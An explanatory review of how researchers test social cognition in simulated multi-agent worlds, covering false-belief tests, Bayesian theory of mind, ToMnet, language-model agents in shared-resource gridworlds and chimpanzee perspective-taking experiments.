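# Testing social cognition in simulated multi-agent worlds: inferring intentions, trust, deception and division of labour

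## What is tested, and in what kind of simulated world

Social cognition is the ability to work out what others want, know and intend, and to use this in dealing with them. Researchers in artificial intelligence test for it by placing several agents in one simulated world and recording what they do. An agent is a program that receives information about the world and chooses actions in it. The world may be a gridworld (a map of squares on which agents move step by step), a board game, or a setting described only in text.

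Some tests check whether an agent can infer another's goals and beliefs from its behaviour. Others require it to decide whom to trust, which means making itself vulnerable to another agent because it expects that agent not to exploit this. Tests of deception check whether an agent intentionally causes another to believe something it takes to be false, and whether agents can detect such deception. Other tests examine how a group divides up its work.

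Agents can easily appear to have these social abilities, but it is hard to establish that they do. Two agents that never collide in a narrow corridor may each be predicting where the other is going, or both may have learned to keep right. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying young children.

### The Sally-Anne test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on chimpanzees. The best-known test for it is a short play with dolls, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed to 61 children in a study of 1985:

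1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out for a walk.
2. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket. The test depends on Sally having a false belief, one that the observer knows to be wrong. If Anne had not moved the marble, a child could answer correctly by pointing to where it was, without thinking about Sally. In the 1985 study, 23 of the 27 children without a diagnosis gave the right answer, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. Children generally pass the test by about age four, according to Leslie (1994).

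A child could also answer wrongly because the story is hard to follow. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, an article from a neuroscience news site, describes the control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally puts a ball in a basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it, and then Anne moves the ball to a box. The child, who has not seen the photograph, must say where the ball will be in it. The plot is as complicated as the original, and the right answer is again the ball's old location, but the child has to reason about a photograph instead of a mind. A child who fails both tasks may only be having trouble following the story, while one who fails only the original task has some particular trouble with beliefs.

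Researchers have since tested machines on the same scenario in other forms, including a gridworld version for ToMnet, a neural network that observes agents and predicts their moves.

### The world as a game

Most of these simulated worlds can be described mathematically as partially observable Markov games. The state *s* covers everything in the world at a given moment, such as where each player stands and which apples hang on which trees. Player *i* sees only a private observation *o*ᵢ, usually the part of the map around it. All players then act at once, and their actions form the joint action *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). The state and joint action determine the probability of each possible next state and give each player its own numerical reward *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action.

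A player's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. A good policy earns a high total reward, with later rewards counting less: *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a game called Gathering. Two players move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a while. Each player sees up to 15 squares ahead. The eight actions are stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, standing still and firing a beam. Two hits from the beam remove a player for a set time. Hitting someone earns no points, but the shooter has all the apples to itself while the other player is gone.

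Private observations make such worlds useful for social tests because one player can know something that another does not. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates perfect information with Go, where both players see every stone, and imperfect information with poker, where players must reason about cards they cannot see. The description of such a world has no entry for beliefs or intentions, so any claim about them must be based on what an agent does, what it reports, or what goes on inside the program.

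### Two ways to build a player

A reinforcement-learning agent is one whose behaviour comes from trial, error and reward inside the environment. The players in Gathering are of this type. Each has a neural network that estimates, for the current view and each of the eight actions, how much reward will follow in the long run. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random, so that it also tries things it would otherwise avoid. Training then moves the estimate, *Q*, towards what happened:

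new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (*r* + γ × best *Q* from the next view − old *Q*)

Suppose the estimate for stepping forward is 2, the step earns an apple (*r* = 1) and the best estimate from the next view is 3. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 2.97 = 3.97. A learning rate α of 0.1 moves the old estimate a tenth of the way to the target, to about 2.2. In the Gathering experiments, training ran for 40 million steps. The rule treats the other player as part of the environment rather than as someone with goals, though a network may still learn to track that player if doing so helps to predict reward.

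A language-model agent is a language model that receives text or images describing the situation and responds with actions or messages. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of five such agents into gridworlds with apples. At every step, each model gets a prompt containing the rules, an 11-by-11 view of the squares around its agent, the available actions, a record of what it has seen the other agents do, and its own earlier notes. It replies with one action and at most one change to its notes. If the reply is invalid, the agent stays where it is. The model's network stays fixed, so information about its partners carries over from step to step only through the notes and records.

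The two types of agent also start with different knowledge. The players in Gathering began knowing nothing and learned all their behaviour from that one game. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about people who trust, cheat and cooperate, very likely including the Sally-Anne story, so its right answers may come partly from recall. The two types overlap, since researchers can train a language model further by reinforcement learning. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) does this in games of conflicting interests, and reports that greedy behaviour can emerge unintentionally, because each agent learns to increase its own reward.

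Self-play complicates the results of both. Zhang and colleagues use the term narrowly, for an agent playing against copies or past versions of itself, a method that has produced play beyond human level in Go and chess. The wider sense, which matters more for social tests, covers any agent that is trained or tested only with copies of itself or with the partners it learned alongside. Such partners share its habits, so smooth teamwork may show only that they all follow the same convention, such as keeping right in a corridor.

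In one of the games used by Guo and colleagues, apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby. Five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard going much longer than teams of any other model, although they too eventually stripped it. When a single copy played with four different models, the orchard died as early as it did for those models' own teams, and Claude lost its advantage in reward. Each result rests on only three sampled maps, but the gap is large. The Melting Pot tests address this problem directly by pairing agents with partners they have never met.

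### Mixed motives in two tables

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two small tables, with numbers from Leibo and colleagues, show how this can happen. The first figure in each cell is player A's reward and the second is player B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
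|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by defecting, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so two players who each maximize their own payoff get 1 apiece, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

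In the stag hunt, catching a stag takes two players, but either can catch a hare alone. If B hunts the stag, A gets 4 by joining in and 3 by hunting a hare. If B hunts a hare, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by hunting the stag. Leibo and colleagues use "greed" for the temptation to exploit a cooperator and "fear" for the worry about ending up with 0. The stag hunt involves only fear, while the prisoner's dilemma involves both.

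In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A gains nothing from predicting B, because defecting gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. In the stag hunt, A's better choice depends on what B is likely to do. If *p* is the probability that B hunts the stag, then hunting the stag is worth 4*p* to A, and hunting hare is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). The stag is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. (In versions where a hare is always worth 3, *p* has to exceed three quarters.) Defecting in a one-round prisoner's dilemma therefore reveals little about how well an agent understands its partner. This changes when the game is repeated, because B can then respond to what A did in the previous round.

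No single action in a gridworld counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues classified whole policies as cooperative or defecting. In Gathering, they did this by how often a player fires its beam. They then played the policies against one another to work out the payoffs. They did the same for Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase prey and earn more if they are close together at the catch. Both games turned out to be prisoner's dilemmas, yet the same kind of change to the learning conditions could encourage cooperation in one and discourage it in the other. Two worlds with the same payoff structure can therefore be very different tests.

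### Four kinds of evidence

Reward is the easiest thing to record, but on its own it is weak evidence of social ability. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025), a set of university slides, shows three robots that each receive a point for collecting an apple, although one contributed nothing. An attentive agent can also receive less reward than the others. In another of the games that Guo and colleagues ran, apples grow only while someone cleans a shared river, and cleaning earns nothing. In a mixed team, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

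Where agents play many matches, researchers often convert wins and losses into an Elo rating, a single score for each player. Only the differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, then

expected win rate = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected win rate is 1/1.316, or roughly 76%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The formula assumes that players can be ranked from weak to strong, which is sometimes false. For example, three agents that always play rock, always paper and always scissors have equal ratings after equal numbers of matches. The formula therefore predicts an even contest between paper and rock, but paper wins every time.

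It is more informative to compare an agent's behaviour in two situations that differ in only one respect. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grow back, and found that players who learned where apples were scarce fired their beams far more than players who learned where they were plentiful. This shows a response to scarcity, but is no evidence that either player had any idea what the other wanted. To test for that, the two situations must differ only in a social fact, such as whether the other agent saw the marble move.

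A third source of evidence is what an agent reports when asked, as the experimenter asks the child about Sally. Language-model agents are easy to question, and they sometimes report such things unprompted in their notes. In the mixed team at the river, Claude's agent wrote of another player, "D never cleans", and carried on cleaning. Two of the other models had in fact almost stopped cleaning. But the prompt already included where each other agent was last seen and what it was doing, so the note may be a fair summary of that text rather than an inference about D's intentions. An agent can also report correctly and still fail to act suitably.

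Finally, researchers can look inside the network with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from the network's internal activity. They record that activity at many moments of play, label each moment with a fact (say, whether the other player can see the apple), and fit a weighted sum of the recorded values that predicts the label. They then test the probe on moments it was not fitted on. If it predicts those labels too, the information is in the network, but the agent may not use it. To find out, researchers can alter that activity and see whether the agent's actions change accordingly.

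## Inferring goals and beliefs by watching an agent act

The child in the Sally-Anne test watches Sally but can't influence what she does. Researchers have put programs in the same position. The program, called the observer, receives a record of an agent moving around a gridworld and has to infer what the agent wants or believes, or predict what it will do next. Some researchers write a theory of how minds produce actions into the observer by hand, while others train a neural network on many examples and let it learn its own way of predicting.

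### Reasoning backwards from actions

The best-known hand-written theory is Bayesian theory of mind. It assumes that agents act roughly rationally, so that they tend to choose actions that get them what they want at little cost. The observer can then calculate how likely each action would be if the agent had a certain goal, and reason backwards from the actions to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as a model of how people understand one another's actions. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

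P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing anything. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every possible goal, then scales the results to add up to 1.

The middle term needs a rule for how goals lead to actions. The usual choice is the softmax rule:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × *Q*(action)) / (sum of exp(β × *Q*) over all available actions)

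Here *Q* is the value of an action to an agent with that goal, meaning the reward it can still expect minus the cost of getting there. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At zero the agent moves at random, and at high values it almost never makes a mistake. Allowing for some mistakes is useful because otherwise a single wrong step would permanently rule out a goal.

Suppose an agent stands in a row of squares with a key at the left end and a coin at the right end. It wants one of them, and the observer considers both equally likely. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and β is 1. If the agent wants the key, stepping right makes its total path two steps longer than stepping left, because it has to walk back. The softmax rule then gives the left step a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, and the right step 0.12. If the agent wants the coin, these probabilities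 are swapped.

The agent steps left. The probability that it wants the key is now

(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

It steps left again, and the probability becomes

(0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.774 / 0.789 ≈ 0.98

If the agent then took a step back, the probability would return to 0.88. The result also depends on the prior. An observer who initially thought that only one agent in ten wants the key would reach about 0.86 after the same two steps.

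### Inferring beliefs as well as goals

This calculation assumes that the agent knows where everything is. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, dropped that assumption. In their scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks: Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

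Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the hidden spot. The 2011 model can reach this conclusion because each of its hypotheses combines desires with initial beliefs. An observer that only considers visible objects as goals cannot, because the Mexican truck is nowhere in the scene. The desires are rewards for the three trucks, each with seven possible values, which makes 343 combinations. The beliefs are probabilities for what stands in the hidden spot. For each hypothesis, the model calculates what the student could see from each square, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and uses the softmax rule to calculate how likely he was to walk the way he did. A student who liked Lebanese food best would have stopped at the Lebanese truck, and one who liked Korean food best would probably never have gone to look.

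Baker and colleagues compared the model's answers with the ratings of 16 people who watched animations of such walks. The correlation was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a version of the model in which the student always knows where the trucks are, it was 0.67 for desires and only 0.11 for beliefs, so the raters clearly took into account what the student could not see.

The figure for beliefs may be lower because movements show beliefs less directly than desires. A woman's reach for a glass shows that she wants a drink more clearly than it shows what she thinks is in it. Observers have to infer beliefs from actions and desires together, and many combinations of belief and desire fit the same path. A student who goes straight to the Korean truck may love Korean food, or may just doubt that anything better is parked around the corner.

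A much simpler method can sometimes do as well. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared an updated version of the model with a formula that contains no mental states at all. The formula turns movement towards or away from a truck directly into a rating, using ten weights fitted to people's answers. On beliefs it did about as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78. On desires it did much worse, with 0.62 against 0.91. (This experiment has the same design and the same number of participants as the one from 2011, and probably uses the same ratings, so it is not an independent confirmation.)

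A second experiment, with 176 people, separated the two methods more clearly. Participants knew which food the agent preferred but could not see where the food carts were, so they had to infer each cart's position from the agent's path. If the agent looked into the north hall, went on to the west hall and then came back north, the west hall probably contained its favourite cart, closed, and the north hall its second choice. The full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula, even though Baker and colleagues had fitted 48 new weights for the formula. A rule that links movements to mental states can match one set of judgements, but it has to be fitted again for each new task.

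All these figures measure agreement with human raters. The researchers designed the paths, so there were no real students whose beliefs could be used to check the answers. They also left five of the 78 paths out of the 2017 analysis because no combination of beliefs and desires made them rational. People often take routes that make no sense, and the method is of little use for interpreting them.

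*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to groups. It used a gridworld version of the stag hunt, with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point, and a stag is worth 20, shared among the hunters who catch it together. The observer considers whether all three hunters are working together, only two of them, or none. Hunters in a team plan as if a single planner controlled them all to maximise their total score. Hunters outside the team each plan for themselves. The rest of the calculation is the same as before, with the softmax rule giving the probability of each move under each hypothesis.

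Thirty-seven people watched nine of these hunts and rated who was cooperating with whom. Both the people and the model could often judge this from a single move. In one scene, a hunter seems to be following another towards a stag but turns off for a hare at the last moment, and the people and the model both changed their answers at once. In another scene, people were quicker than the model to assume cooperation, perhaps because they expect it from the start. But in all nine scenes, cooperating meant converging on the same spot, so an observer that only measured whether hunters were getting closer together might also have done well. Shum and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing with doors that one agent can open for another. Their method also needs far more computation as the number of agents grows.

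### ToMnet

In all these models, people decided in advance that minds contain beliefs and desires and how these lead to actions. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, wanted to find out how much of this a neural network could learn by itself. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts:

- The character net receives records of what an agent did in earlier episodes and condenses them into a short list of numbers, which can capture lasting traits such as a favourite object.
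- The mental-state net does the same for the current episode up to the present moment.
- The prediction net combines both lists with the current map. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next move, for which objects it will end up taking, and for which squares it will visit.

During training, the network receives a few episodes from one agent and predicts what that agent does next. Its connections are then adjusted so that it would have given the actual behaviour a higher probability, and the process repeats with another agent. Because the agents keep changing, memorizing any one of them helps little, and the network has to learn to predict a new agent's behaviour from a few examples. Researchers call this meta-learning.

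ToMnet's predictions came close to those of Bayes' rule for very simple agents, which move at random with fixed probabilities. It also learned to weigh an agent's preferences against the penalty for moving, although nobody had programmed this reasoning into it. In one experiment, every agent had a favourite among four objects, but a fifth of the agents were penalised heavily for each step and so usually took whatever was nearest. ToMnet predicted that an agent that had once walked a long way to an orange object would go to the orange object again from anywhere on the map, while one that had taken a green object close by would again take something near.

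Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested ToMnet on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see only nearby squares and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet predicted the behaviour of new agents best when it had both the character net and the mental-state net. It gave the agent's actual next move a probability of about 33% on average without either net and about 48% with both. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported prediction errors.) ToMnet's character summaries of the agents without memory formed two clusters, one for agents that explored by keeping a wall on their left and one for those that kept it on their right. The researchers had not previously noticed this difference.

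### Swaps that the agent did not see

The best-known experiment with ToMnet is a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test. The agent has memory but sees only the 5×5 block of squares around it. It earns a reward for stepping on a star and another for then reaching its favourite of four coloured objects. When it steps on the star, there is a 0.1 probability that the four objects swap places. If they swap outside its view, the agent acts as though nothing had changed, usually heading for a square its favourite object has left.

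Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others. Each group came from only ten trained networks. The researchers made four versions of each network by relabelling the objects, so that an agent that preferred blue objects became one that preferred pink ones. The test therefore covered only ten unfamiliar networks, all with the same design and training as the familiar ones.

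The researchers first built mazes by hand in which the agent sees its favourite object, a blue one, and has to walk away from it to reach the star. They compared the agent's behaviour with and without a swap. If the agent was close enough to see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back towards the blue object's old position, but if it was too far away, the swap did not affect its next move. ToMnet predicted both patterns, even though it received the whole map and so always had the information that the objects had moved.

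The pattern also appeared in randomly generated mazes, but less sharply. The agents' reactions stopped at the edge of their view, while ToMnet's predicted reactions faded gradually with distance. ToMnet therefore predicted some response to swaps that no agent could have seen. An observer that knew exactly how far the agents could see would have predicted none. When ToMnet was trained on a mixture of agents with different fields of view, it learned to infer from past behaviour roughly how far each one could see, and it predicted that short-sighted agents would miss more of the swaps.

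Most surprisingly, ToMnet's predictions showed the same pattern even when it was trained without any swaps. Those training examples used the same agents, but none of them involved a false belief about a swapped object.

### From predicting to attributing

These results rule out some simple explanations. If ToMnet had always predicted that agents would head for their favourite object's actual location, it would have failed whenever a swap happened out of their view. It also can't have merely memorized how agents behave after distant swaps, since one version was trained without any such examples.

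Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a theory of mind that includes false beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents with a limited view. But their results also fit another explanation. Even in a world without swaps, an agent's next step depends on its route so far and on what lies within a couple of squares of it. A network that has learned this regularity will predict no reaction to a distant change. It needs only a rule about behaviour, without any representation of what the agent thinks (the next section deals with explanations of this kind). Such a rule would naturally produce the gradual fading, though a rough estimate of what the agent can see could equally produce it.

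Several limits of the experiment make it harder to choose between these explanations. Rabinowitz and colleagues mention all of these limits except the large amount of training.

ToMnet had a complete view of the world, so it always had as much information as the agent or more. It was never tested on the opposite case, which people also face in ordinary life, where someone else knows something they do not. In the second food-cart experiment, for example, participants had to use the agent's path as evidence about a world they could not see.

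ToMnet's training was supervised, so it received the right answer after every prediction. This is a minor limitation for predicting actions, because an observer who keeps watching will see what an agent does next. It is more serious for beliefs, which people cannot observe directly while they learn to infer them. In a later experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. It did this well, and it predicted more false reports from agents with a narrower view. However, the reports did not guide the agents' behaviour, because they came from the same memory that the agents used to choose their moves but through a separate output.

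ToMnet also needed far more training than a child receives. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. To see that many, the baby would have needed 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day since birth. This difference makes it risky to assume that similar performance comes from the same ability, though it does not prove that ToMnet works differently from a baby.

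Finally, ToMnet never acts. It cannot warn an agent that the blue object has moved, mislead the agent, or get to the object first. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) argues that an observer must take part in the world as well as watch it, because the whole purpose of having a theory of mind is to deal better with others. That may be too strict as a definition, since a spectator at a chess match can understand the players without playing. The argument is more convincing as a point about evidence, because an observer that acts can use its inferences in many different ways, and a rule that only predicts the next step would soon fail.

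ToMnet shows that a network can predict how agents with false beliefs will behave, including agents that it was not trained on. To show that it also attributes beliefs to those agents, researchers would need to find the part of the network that represents an agent's belief, change it, and check that the predictions change to match. This is easy in the Bayesian models, where the belief is a variable in the program, but harder in ToMnet, where any representation of the belief is spread across many unlabelled numbers.

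### Newer models with separate beliefs and desires

Two models from 2026 are attempts to bring these labels back while still learning from data. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) moved from small gridworlds to a map of a real university campus with 3,185 points. They simulated 100 pedestrians with individual preferences, who each made 1,000 trips along the shortest route. The model is given the first part of a trip and predicts where it will end. It has three layers named after beliefs, desires and intentions, each feeding into the next.

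The researchers scored the predictions with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of all the predicted probabilities. Zero is perfect, and 2 means complete confidence in the wrong destination. After a quarter of the trip, HiVAE scored 0.10, far better than ToMnet at 0.86 and a Bayesian observer at 0.96. After 95% of the trip, the Bayesian observer had improved to 0.42, while HiVAE was still at 0.10. Doering and colleagues regard this as a sign of stability, but it is odd, because a model that infers people's intentions from their movements should make fewer mistakes when they have almost arrived.

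The names of the layers are also not evidence that the layers represent mental states. The model was trained to predict destinations and reconstruct its own inputs, and nothing in the training tested whether the "belief" layer represented beliefs. The simulated pedestrians had no false beliefs for the model to find. Doering and colleagues say that the layers are not tied to actual mental states.

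Doering, Malladi and colleagues address this directly with their next model, in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026). They simulated people who choose among 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Every place is open, but a person may wrongly believe that up to five are closed, and so go elsewhere. The model takes in a person's past trips, recent trips and current path. From the trips it produces one list of numbers for what the person wants and another for which places the person thinks are open. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two lists and the current path. The simulator supplies the true desires and beliefs only during training.

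After seeing half of a trip, the new model picked the right destination out of 24 in 36% of cases. A Bayesian observer was right in 35%, even though it had a built-in description of how the simulated people walk. That description helped much more once the whole path was visible, when the Bayesian observer was right in 93% of cases and the model in 56%.

More importantly, the researchers can now edit a belief or a desire and see how the prediction changes, which they could not do with ToMnet. When they replaced the inferred desires of people halfway through a trip with a desire for another type of place, the probability of that type of place rose by about 34 percentage points on average. When they instead marked the person's actual destination as "believed closed", its probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar people and 2.4 points for new ones. The effect for familiar people was no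 longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for many trips coming from the same person.

The belief list also had an F1 score of only 33% for places that people wrongly thought were closed. (This score combines how many of these places the model finds with how often it is right when it names one, and 100% is perfect.) When Doering and colleagues removed beliefs from the model, it predicted destinations about as well as before, but removing desires made it clearly worse. This is partly because false beliefs were rare in the simulation, and the model found them more easily in a version where they were common. Still, the result fits the food-truck studies' finding that beliefs are harder than desires to infer from someone's movements.

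A stricter check made the same edit in the simulated person and compared where that person then went with the model's first choice. The two agreed in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and on how common false beliefs were. The edits usually push the model's predictions in the right direction, but the edited model is poor at predicting exactly what a person with different beliefs would do.

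The simulation also makes beliefs easier to identify than in real life. The model's main clue is that someone has stopped going to a place they often visited. Preferences never change in this world, so a false belief is the natural explanation. A real person who stops going to a café may think it has closed, but may also have given up coffee. Real movement data also lacks labels for what people believed at the time. Doering and colleagues suggest using disruptions that became public at a known moment. If travellers change their route only after the announcement, that is some evidence of when their beliefs changed.

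## Whether agents that act represent what others see and intend

ToMnet and the later observers only watch other agents. An agent that acts can also use what it infers about them, for example by taking food that a stronger rival has not noticed. Chimpanzees do this, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether they do it because they understand what a rival can see. The same arguments apply to artificial agents, but researchers can also examine these agents' networks and alter what they find.

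### Chimpanzees competing for food

When a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee can both see and reach a piece of food, the dominant nearly always gets it. *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) used this to test whether subordinates take account of what dominants can see. Pairs competed for two pieces of food, and in some trials one piece was visible only to the subordinate. Subordinates quite often got food in these trials.

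A subordinate could manage this just by watching where the dominant goes and heading for the other piece. In some trials, Hare and colleagues therefore gave the subordinate a small head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant came in. They ruled out this explanation and concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and cannot see.

*Animal mindreading*, a review of the field by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2014), describes a follow-up from 2001. An experimenter hid food while the subordinate watched. The dominant's door was sometimes open, so that it could watch too, and sometimes closed. Subordinates were more likely to get the food if the door had been closed. They also did better if a different dominant competed in place of the one that had watched.

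### The argument from behaviour rules

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that no experiment of this type can show that chimpanzees have any idea of seeing. They accept that chimpanzees sort behaviour into abstract categories, such as "threat display", and use these to predict what will happen next. Their argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can observe seeing directly. A chimpanzee that thinks a rival has seen the food must base this on something observable, such as the rival having been there with its face towards the food.
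2. So a chimpanzee that reasons about seeing must also have noticed the observable pattern.
3. The pattern is enough to predict what the rival will do. "He was facing the food, so he will probably go for it" gives the same prediction as "He was facing the food, so he saw it, so he knows where it is, so he will probably go for it."
4. A chimpanzee with an idea of seeing and one without it will therefore behave in the same way, and the experiment cannot tell them apart.

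Swapping the dominants does not settle whether the subordinate represents what they saw. If Joe watched someone hide the food and Mary then comes in to compete, the subordinate only needs to notice that Joe was facing the food and Mary was not there. Each further control introduces another observable difference, and a rule about that difference can always explain the subordinate's behaviour.

Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, reply that such rules are ad hoc, because each covers only some of the results and there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. This reply is reasonable for chimpanzees, because an understanding of what others see would explain many results that otherwise each need their own rule. It is much weaker for artificial agents, because a reinforcement-learning agent has usually had exactly the experiences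 it would need, thousands of times.

Heyes agrees that the experiments leave room for simpler explanations, but she thinks "behaviour reading" is too vague to be a useful rival theory. If it covers any rule a researcher can imagine, no result could rule it out. She prefers specific alternatives that have evidence of their own. In one experiment, people counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower when a figure in the middle of the room faced only some of the dots, which suggested that they took its point of view automatically. But other researchers found that an arrow in place of the figure slowed people just as much, so the figure may simply have directed attention to one side, as any object with a clear front would.

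Heyes also favours a middle position, which Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly call minimal theory of mind. An animal might keep track of where another last encountered an object and expect the other to act as if the object were still there. It could then predict many of the other's mistakes without a concept of belief, much as an animal can avoid rotten food without knowing toxicology.

### Goggles tests

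The third step of Povinelli and Vonk's argument depends on the subject having learned how others behave when the observable pattern is present. They therefore propose testing with a cue that the subject has never seen anyone else use. Heyes had suggested this type of test, now known as the goggles test, in 1998. In Povinelli and Vonk's version, a chimpanzee plays with two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one when it is over her head, but not through the red one. She can then beg for food from one of two people wearing these buckets over their heads. If she chooses the person in the blue bucket, she cannot be following a rule learned from watching others, because she has never watched anyone wear either bucket. The colour must also be arbitrary, so that it doesn't give the answer away.

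The results with real apes are mixed. Chimpanzees failed a version with buckets. They also failed the first of two experiments in *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015), which tested whether they would follow the gaze of someone wearing a mask. In the second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes while a human competitor watched from the other side. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid made of fine mesh. The chimpanzees had seen through the mesh while the lids were open, but once the lids were closed, both looked opaque from where they sat, though the competitor could still see through the mesh. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They did not improve during the test, so they probably did not learn the answer from the rewards. The effect is small, but it was no larger when one lid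 was plainly transparent, so the mesh does not seem to have been what made the task difficult.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles test with a false-belief test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Apes first learned that a cloth barrier was either opaque or see-through. They then watched a video in which a man went behind an identical-looking barrier while someone in an ape costume took an object out of its box. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there. The other apes showed no such preference. However, the two groups did not differ in where they looked first.

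Even a clear pass might not show that a chimpanzee represents what others see. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that Povinelli and Vonk's test is open to their own objection. Karg and colleagues describe one way a chimpanzee could pass without representing what others see. It might learn "can be seen through" as a property of the lid, like its colour, and combine this with an old rule about avoiding food that lies in a rival's line of sight. But the chimpanzee would at least be applying its own experience to someone else, which it could not do with only a rule about faces and bodies.

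### The food competition as a gridworld

*What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) recommends the chimpanzee experiment as a test for artificial agents. Unlike the Sally-Anne test, it requires no language and gives the agent a definite goal, which is to get as much food as possible. Aru, Vicente and their colleagues built a simple version, which *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail.

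The world contains one piece of food and two agents, a subordinate that learns by trial and error and a dominant that does not learn. The subordinate gets +1000 points for eating the food when the food is out of the dominant's view, and −1000 when it is in view. The −1000 stands in for the punishment a real subordinate could expect. The subordinate also loses 0.1 points per step, and the episode ends after 100 steps, so it loses at most 10 points by staying away from the food. It should therefore go for the food whenever it is more likely than not that the dominant can't see the food.

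Labash and colleagues trained four versions of the subordinate, combining two kinds of map with two kinds of move. The map was either fixed, with north always at the top, or centred on the agent and turning with it. The moves were either compass directions or directions relative to the agent, such as "forward" and "left". The version with both the map and the moves relative to the agent did best by far. When tested from every possible starting arrangement, it took 93.4% of the food that was safe to eat and avoided 99.3% of the food that was not.

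Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which is working out what another individual can see, from level 2, which is working out how it looks to them. Labash and colleagues place their agent below both, at "level 0", which they define as level 1 behaviour that appears only after extensive training on the same task. Chimpanzees and children solve level 1 tasks without such training. The agent trained for 20 million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes. There are only about 26,400 starting arrangements, so it had probably already encountered nearly all of the test positions.

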